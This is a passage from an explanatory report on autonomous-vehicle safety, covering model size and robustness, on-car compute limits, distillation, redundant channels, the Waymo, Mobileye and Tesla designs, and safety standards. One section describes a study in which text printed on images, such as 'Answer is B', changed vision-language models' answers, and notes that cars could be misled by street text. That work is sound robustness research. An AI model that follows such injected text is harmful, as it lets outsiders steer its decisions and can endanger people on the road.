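Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a more direct claim about capacity and distribution shift. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Their theorem limits the model's error when somebody shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$:

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{normal error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + \text{a small term}$$

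Here $d$ is the dimension of the task, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ is the size of each attention head (a component of a transformer), which the paper uses as its measure of capacity. It concludes that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so tolerating twice the shift would require heads four times as large.

The theorem covers a heavily simplified transformer with one layer, linear attention and none of the other processing layers that real models contain. Its tasks are linear regressions with normally distributed coefficients, and the theorem assumes that training has found the best possible parameters.

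Even for this model, the argument has gaps. The paper's first lemma is that the trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and the formula for those predictions doesn't contain $m$. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from an assumption about how sensitivity scales with head size, so the theorem assumes rather than proves that larger heads make a model less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues report checking key derivations with proof-checking software, but such software can't test whether an assumption is realistic.

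The conclusion about $\sqrt{m}$ also leaves out the $\rho^2$ term, which doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. The paper gives $C_2$ as 1/2. If a prompt has 16 examples and an extra error of 0.5 is acceptable, that term alone limits the guarantee to shifts of at most 2, however large the model is.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They mislabeled some of the examples in the prompt and estimated what share could be mislabeled before accuracy fell below 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, with eight examples, the tolerated share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, however, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model than for the 7-billion one, at 0.60 against 0.57.

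A model that gives the original answer when 60% of its examples contradict it is largely ignoring the examples. That is useful if an attacker supplied them, but harmful if the task has changed. The test as described mislabelled at most half of the examples, so tolerated shares above 0.5 are presumably extrapolated. Across all 21 models, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.90 with the share of mislabelled examples a model tolerated. This resembles Kirupakaran's result for small images, where accuracy predicted robustness well and the number of parameters added very little to the prediction.

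### Larger models that change their answers

In some image experiments, larger models were less stable. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about pictures. They recorded how often the answer changed when they shifted, cropped, resized or rotated the picture, or printed a short text on it. The text, such as "Answer is B", always named an option the model hadn't chosen.

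The table covers the Qwen3-VL family on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects. "Any change" is the share of questions for which at least one alteration changed the answer.

| Parameters | Answers changed by text | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.254 | 0.453 |
| 4 billion | 0.488 | 0.705 |
| 8 billion | 0.385 | 0.612 |
| 32 billion | 0.393 | 0.616 |

All three larger models changed their answers more often than the smallest one, but instability didn't rise steadily with size, since the 4-billion-parameter model was the least stable. Wani and colleagues don't rely on the 32-billion-parameter model because its accuracy was unexpectedly low under their scoring method, but the comparison holds without it. In both of the other families they tested, the larger model was also more accurate and less stable. In Gemma-3, for example, the rate of answers changed by text rose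 from 0.202 at 4 billion parameters to 0.318 at 12 billion.

Most of the text's effect came from its meaning. On another set of questions, "Answer is B" and similar phrases changed 19.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers, random letters changed 6.4%, and an empty box changed 4.3%. A larger model may read the text better and so be more likely to follow it. This weakness matters for cars that use a vision-language model, since streets are full of text that isn't addressed to the car. A car that uses only a detector with fixed classes doesn't follow written instructions, though signs altered in other ways can still fool it.

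The measure also counts every changed answer as instability, even a change from wrong to right, so its rates are not error rates. Such corrections were possible because the printed option was never the model's own choice.

Wani and colleagues also measured how far the text moved the internal representation, and found that it could move a lot even when the answer stayed the same. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the text moved one of the representations they measured by 78% of the average distance between two unrelated pictures, compared with 4% for shifting the picture slightly. The larger Gemma model's representation moved more than the smaller one's.

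Language models that use software tools show similar results. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed lowered it by about 40% and temporary tool failures by about 30%. Larger size alone didn't close these gaps. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered examples, its accuracy under altered conditions became comparable to that of open models with 14 billion parameters. It also handled tool failures better, although its training had included none.

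This suggests that developers of driving systems may gain more from adding examples of fog, glare and unusual road layouts than from adding parameters. A larger network can make better use of such examples, but it still needs them.

### What fits in the car

A driving model has to finish its calculation in time for the car to act on the result. Suppose a car's chip can read 300 gigabytes a second from memory, and each parameter takes up one byte. A 72-billion-parameter model like the largest one in the brain-scan study would take 0.24 seconds just to read its parameters once. At 40 km/h, the car travels 2.7 metres in that time.

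If the planner has to produce ten plans a second, this chip could read at most 30 billion parameters per plan. Many models generate a plan step by step and read their parameters again for each step. Waymo's research models used 22 steps to cover 11 seconds. With 22 full reads per plan, the limit falls to about 1.4 billion parameters, and detection and tracking also need a share of the hardware. A model in a data centre could be larger, but the car would depend on a mobile connection to brake.

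Baniodeh and colleagues see their small models as an advantage, since the best model for a given training budget may be small enough to run quickly in the car. A small model can also be run more times per scene. They had models of three sizes generate between 8 and 1,024 possible trajectories per scene, then reduced these to six representative ones. With enough trajectories, a small model could match a larger one, but beyond a certain point the larger model was more efficient. They suggest that a car could spend more computation on difficult scenes and less on easy ones. However, the car would have to recognise which scenes are difficult, and a model that is confident in a wrong prediction would fail to do this.

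#### Distilling a large model into a small one

Distillation is a way to transfer some of a large model's ability to a small one. Engineers run the large model, called the teacher, on many recordings, and train a small model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. If the teacher gives class $k$ a probability of $q_k$ and the student gives it $p_k$, training minimises

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

The teacher's output conveys more than an ordinary label. A blurred shape at the roadside might be labelled "pedestrian", while the teacher outputs 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "post". The student can learn from these values that the image is ambiguous. The teacher can also process unlabelled recordings, which makes far more training data available.

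However, the student has less capacity than the teacher, and training on average error favours common scenes. Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a person lying on the road. If the teacher misses 1% of these people and the student misses 50%, the student's overall error rate rises by only about 0.0005 percentage points. An engineer who compared only the two models' average error rates would conclude that the distillation had worked. Giving rare scenes more weight during training can reduce this gap if the recordings contain them and somebody has identified them.

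Distillation can also discard information about uncertainty. If the teacher is an ensemble, its average predicted probability for a shape can be 0.50 because its members make conflicting predictions or because they all predict values near 0.50. A student trained only on the averages can't distinguish the two cases, so it loses disagreement as a sign that the input may be unfamiliar. Engineers can train the student to reproduce the disagreement as well, but only on the recordings they have, so there is no guarantee that it will match the ensemble in a new city.

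The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, including confident ones, and adds its own, so a temperature or detection threshold fitted for the teacher may not suit the student. Engineers have to measure calibration and the rate of missed pedestrians on the student itself, using the exact version that will run on the car's chip, because rounding the parameters to save memory can change the outputs again.

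## Independent checks, redundancy and safety standards

A car can fail less often than any of the networks inside it if another system catches their mistakes. A second set of sensors can detect a pedestrian the cameras missed, and a separate program can reject a dangerous path before the car follows it. The value of such a check depends mainly on how often it fails when the network does.

### Two channels with a shared cause

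Suppose a car has one perception channel that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Each misses one object in 10,000, and the car reacts if either detects something. If the misses are independent, the chance that both channels miss the same object is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

Now let 1% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a kind of obstacle that was missing from both sets of training data. If $m$ is the miss rate of each channel and $\beta$ is the share of misses with a common cause,

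$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta m + \bigl((1-\beta)\,m\bigr)^2$$

The first term is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, so the pair now misses about 100 times as many objects.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

Shared causes also reduce the benefit of improving the channels. Cutting each channel's misses by a factor of 10 would cut the pair's misses by a factor of 100 if the channels missed objects independently, but only by a factor of 10 with $\beta$ at 1%. Adding a third channel doesn't help against a cause that affects all three.

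Some shared causes of failure are physical, such as a failed power supply or mud over every sensor. Learned channels can also share training recordings, annotators or a pre-trained network, and these connections do not appear on a wiring diagram.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) tested several designs by introducing faults into simulated driving. When only the main channel made a wrong prediction, a single-channel design crashed in 78% of runs, while a design with a second channel never crashed. When the faults affected both channels' models of the surroundings, collisions increased in all three two-channel designs. Adding a third channel, despite its own limitations, allowed the car to keep driving in more of these tests.

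### Which channel to believe

A car that reacts whenever either channel detects something will also react to false alarms from either one. The table is based on the assumption that each channel misses one in 1,000 real objects, raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, and errs independently of the others.

| The car brakes if | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel detects something | 1,000 per million | 1,000 per million |
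| Either of two channels does | 1 per million | 2,000 per million |
| Both of two channels do | 2,000 per million | 1 per million |
| At least two of three channels do | 3 per million | 3 per million |

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, but not when three systems each draw the lane in a slightly different place. For such cases, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of Mobileye slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, proposes a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The primary predicts the lane, and the guardian checks whether the prediction is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's prediction.

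This arrangement produces a wrong result only if two of the three systems fail. The guardian can accept a wrong prediction, or it can reject a prediction (rightly or wrongly) when the fallback is wrong. If each system fails independently with probability $\epsilon$, these cases add up to about $3\epsilon^2$, the same as for the majority vote. But if a share $\beta$ of the primary's failures also causes the guardian to fail, the total rises by about $\beta\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at one in 1,000 and $\beta$ at 10%, the failure rate rises from 3 per million to about 100 per million.

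The software that switches between systems can fail too, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that research on algorithms tends to neglect such failures. The guardian also has to detect that something is wrong, which cars have often failed to do. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* analysed reports of human takeovers during test drives and found that the test driver, rather than the car, had initiated most of them, though some of those drivers were probably being cautious.

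### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo described its current design in two blog posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Its cars combine cameras and lidar with radar, which measures speeds and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. They use detailed maps as another source of information. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better with all three sensor types than when the company left one or more out.

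Waymo has merged the software's many specialised models into fewer, larger ones. One network combines the three types of sensor data for quick reactions. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are still physically clear. A third network, the decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

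Training can adjust all these parts together, so the system is end-to-end by Guan and colleagues' definition. Waymo rejects the "pure" version, which turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that other software can inspect. A separate layer in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision.

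Waymo describes this layer as independent and AI-based, but it may not be fully independent. According to Waymo's December post, the decoder that proposes the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the sensor network has lost a pedestrian, the decoder may propose a path through them while the information that reaches the checker shows an empty road. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how much information the checker gets directly from the sensors.

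For example, suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of the dangerous paths whose causes it doesn't share. With no shared causes, a dangerous path would get through once in a million hours. If 10% of the dangerous paths came from objects that neither the model nor the checker detected, one would get through about every 10,000 hours.

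The layer should be much better at catching errors that arise after perception, such as a path that cuts too close to a car on the object list. It didn't stop Waymo's cars from continuing to enter closed freeway lanes in 2026. A check can't enforce a closure that the car hasn't recognised or a rule that nobody has written.

The same foundation model underlies Waymo's driver, the simulator used to test it and the "Critic", a program that searches recordings for bad driving. If the model represents some kind of object poorly, the car may mishandle it, the simulator may never generate it and the Critic may miss it. Complaints from passengers, police reports and crash records don't depend on the model, so they can reveal problems that all three have missed. Waymo could also measure how much the checker depends on the sensor network by deleting road users from the network's output and counting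 how often the checker still blocks the path.

Some evidence suggests that a checking layer is useful even for a mediocre planner. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner in simulation with and without a layer that replaced unsafe paths. The layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. That planner is now old, and a better one would leave fewer collisions for the layer to prevent.

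### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye, which sells driving chips and software to car makers, separates its channels at an earlier stage. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one subsystem uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each must detect everything that matters and build a complete model of the surroundings, and the company has built development cars that drive on either subsystem alone. In a system that merges all the sensor data first, a single network can miss an object that one sensor recorded clearly.

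Mobileye's target in its work with car makers is 10 million hours between failures, according to *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024). That is about 50 times the 190,000 hours between serious-injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark, but Mobileye's figure is for critical interventions by a human driver rather than crashes. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, counts collisions and gives a goal of 1 million or 10 million hours. It calculates that reaching even 1 million hours on German motorways requires a perception error rate below one in 100,000.

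*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel when it owned Mobileye, explains how two subsystems could together reach the target of $10^7$ hours between failures. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, ten times better than the target. Mobileye also assumes independence when it multiplies the two subsystems' chances of missing an object.

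If 1% of failures were shared, however, the pair would fail about once in a million hours, ten times the target rate. It would meet the target only if just under 0.1% of failures, or fewer, were shared.

The claimed reduction in testing also comes from assuming that the subsystems fail independently. Mobileye says that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for a merged system. The first figure agrees with the rule of three, by which 30,000 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 hours. By the same rule, to prove that fewer than 0.1% of failures are shared, engineers would have to collect 3,000 failures of one subsystem and find that the other was working every time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the complete system against the target.

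Engineers can get evidence about independence more efficiently by testing in conditions where failures are common, such as low sun or heavy rain, and tracing the cause of each failure. They should also check whether the subsystems share training labels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's slides describe an automatic labelling process that uses lidar and a large offline model. If both subsystems learn from those labels, a systematic labelling mistake could lead both to make the same error.

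#### Explicit driving rules

Mobileye also separates perception from the decision about how to drive. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model is a set of formulas for safe driving that engineers write themselves instead of training a network to learn them. Weast lists five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

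The first rule sets a minimum following distance. If the rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $b_f$. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking is 5 for the rear car and 8 for the front one, the required distance is 29 metres. If the front car could brake like a racing car, at 20 metres per second squared, the distance would be 44 metres. Someone therefore has to decide how extreme a case the car should allow for. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully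 autonomous driving*, want providers to be open about that choice, in addition to matching human crash rates.

Rules of this kind don't depend on the network's confidence in a class. Weast notes that if an object's classification keeps changing, the car can use the worst reasonable assumption across all the candidate classes, which would have been relevant in Tempe. He also argues that only some perception errors should count as failures. Missing an object 50 metres off the road doesn't matter if detecting it wouldn't have changed how the car drove.

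However, the rules can't protect a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that RSS assumes perception detects every road user perfectly. In *The Safety Shell*'s simulations, a design with an RSS layer had to brake abruptly, at 8 metres per second squared, and couldn't continue its trip in any test where an object stayed in front of the car.

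#### Bias and variance

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz defend the design using the standard statistical division of a learning system's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that arises because the system's structure can't express the truth, and variance is the error from fitting the training data too closely and failing on new cases. Passing a list of objects to the planner adds bias, since the list leaves things out, but it reduces variance because the planner has much less to learn. An end-to-end system avoids that bias but needs far more data to reduce the variance.

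Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate how much driving data is needed to find rare failures with a hypothetical 1,000 situations, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving. Together these cause a failure every million hours on average, so engineers have to fix 900 of them to reach one failure every 10 million hours. With a million cars each driving an hour a day, the fleet would at first encounter about one of these situations a day, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that fixing 900 would take around three years. But on their assumptions it would take about 6.3 years, because encounters become less frequent as engineers fix the situations. A fleet of 10 million cars would need about seven and a half months. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how rare situations are really distributed.

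The slides add an objection to training one network on all sensors at once. In a simplified mathematical example, radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard. The network first learns to use the easy sensors, and can then learn to use the camera only from the few examples on which they fail. If those are one in 1,000, learning to use the camera takes about 1,000 times as long as it would if the network were trained on the camera alone. Engineers can avoid this by training the camera network separately first, so the result counts against one way of training rather than against end-to-end systems in general.

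### The case for end-to-end learning

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end systems. Their main argument is that a list of objects leaves out details that matter for driving. In a post on X in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described birds on a road, some about to cross and others content to stay put. A driver can see the difference, but it's hard to define a field for it in an object list. In an end-to-end system, training can preserve any visual detail that improves the driving. Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede part of this argument, that a list of objects may not be rich enough to describe reality.

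Elluswamy also argued that engineers can't write down every trade-off that drivers make, such as whether to go through a deep puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, and that it is easier to learn such choices from examples. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz replied that the examples include bad habits. Most drivers roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those recordings from its training data. In their view, this moved the human rules from the driving software to the selection of data, where mistakes may be harder to find.

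Wayve, a British company that licenses its software to car makers, emphasises driving in new places. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, a 2021 paper by Hawke, Kendall and colleagues at the company, argues that detailed maps and hand-designed parts make expansion slow, while a learned system can improve everywhere as its data grow. Wayve's cars have since driven in cities in Europe, North America and Japan without such maps, though with a person on board. These drives are evidence that the system can drive competently in unfamiliar places, but they don't measure how often it would have crashed without the person.

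End-to-end systems can produce intermediate results that engineers can check. Waabi, a Canadian company that started with trucks, calls its model interpretable for this reason, and it tests the model extensively in its own simulator. Tesla's network can output objects and occupied space too. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think these extra outputs also help the network learn, since rare vehicles appear at the roadside far more often than directly in front of the car. Mobileye uses an end-to-end output as one of its redundant components, so the companies' designs are more similar than their marketing suggests. They differ most clearly in how much authority they give to a check outside the main network.

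#### Tesla's driverless record

In July 2026, Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor or a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises a later, more detailed company report on 3.1 million miles driven between 22 January and 18 October 2026 with no safety employee in the car. The last column of the table gives the chance of a clean record if Tesla's cars had crashed at the rate the company estimates for human drivers.

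| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Tesla | Chance of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Collision with an airbag deployed | 4.1 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |

The injury result would be strong evidence if both columns counted the same kind of collision, but they don't. Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which its car made the first contact. It excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo's main figures include such crashes. The pedestrian result and the record on serious injuries provide almost no evidence. Human drivers would have had only about 0.65 serious-injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate.

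The roads were also easier. According to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek, the driverless trips are mostly at low speeds in limited areas and avoid highways. In 43 crash reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. (Some of these crashes happened before the period in Tesla's report, so they can't be divided by its 3.1 million miles.)

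Tesla's safeguards include remote staff who can take control of a car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) describes five low-speed collisions that followed such a takeover. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' safe driving is due to the neural network. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the car.

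On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

None of these figures comes from a test in which the designs drove the same routes in the same conditions, so they can't show which design is safer. Other companies besides Waymo also have money at stake. Tesla has built its cars around cameras and would gain if cameras were enough. Wayve and Waabi would gain if a new city needed little extra engineering. Mobileye sells the redundant design it recommends, and CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reports that Mobileye plans to start its own robotaxi service in 2027.

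### What the standards require

Without a common road test, a developer has to justify its own design, and four published standards set out how.

The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. They combine these ratings into a level from A to D, where D is the strictest. For level D, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation. Software has no such target, because a program with a bug fails every time the same conditions occur. Instead, the standard regulates how engineers specify, write, review and test it.

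The approach in ISO 26262 suits a braking program much better than a neural network, because a reviewer can't trace any of the network's millions of parameters to a written requirement. To work around this, the standard lets engineers divide a level-D requirement between two components that each meet a lower level, such as B, if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. They then have to search for shared causes of failure, which for learned components should include shared training data.

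A network can also miss a pedestrian when the chip works and the code is correct, for example because it never learned to recognise a person under a blanket. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this that arise without a fault. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or an unusual load on a lorry, and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They aim to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers a detector's overconfidence if it can lead the car to do something dangerous.

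ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers must derive a network's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, specify and check training data as carefully as other parts of the product, and keep monitoring the network after release. The specification doesn't set a maximum expected calibration error for detectors. This is sensible because a useless detector can easily score zero, but it means developers must choose a measure themselves and justify it.

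#### The safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The standard covers the whole autonomous product and doesn't prescribe a particular design or test. An assessor independent of the developers checks that the argument is complete and that the evidence supports it.

A small part of such an argument might concern a car that keeps its speed when the reported probability of an obstacle is below 0.001:

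- **Claim:** Among stretches of road with a reported probability below 0.001, fewer than one in 1,000 contain an obstacle.
- **Evidence:** The developer checked 3,000 independent stretches of this kind and found no obstacle.
- **Assumption:** The 3,000 stretches resemble the roads on which the car will drive.
- **Monitoring:** The developer counts obstacles that the fleet finds on such stretches, and withdraws the claim if there are too many.

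The assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because it fails when the car reaches a new city or the weather changes. Writing it down at least lets the assessor question it. UL 4600 also requires developers to monitor whether their claims still hold after release, which matters for a fleet whose software changes every few weeks. But a well-organised argument can still rest on poor evidence, and the argument's quality depends heavily on the assessor's skill and independence.

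### Which rules are binding

No US federal law requires a robotaxi company to follow any of these four standards. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The regulator can demand a recall if it finds a defect. Car makers often require their suppliers by contract to follow ISO 26262.

Binding American rules mostly require reporting. Federal rules cover crashes, and since 2014 California has required companies with testing permits to report every takeover by a safety driver. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* lists more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Takeover counts are a poor measure of safety because a cautious test driver makes a system look worse. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a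 driverless car breaks a traffic law.

European regulators check more before a car goes on sale. Under a 2022 EU regulation, an authority must approve a fully automated vehicle. It tests the vehicle and audits how the manufacturer manages safety. The regulation sets an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the standard at a careful and competent human driver, but the government doesn't plan to have the full system in force until the second half of 2027.

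Two proposals could change this. A UN forum of vehicle regulators scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a global regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring on the road. It would bind only the countries that apply it, and the United States would have to write it into its own rules. NHTSA has also drafted a rule for vehicles without steering wheels, according to Tesla Mag, but the rule has no legal force until the agency finalizes it.
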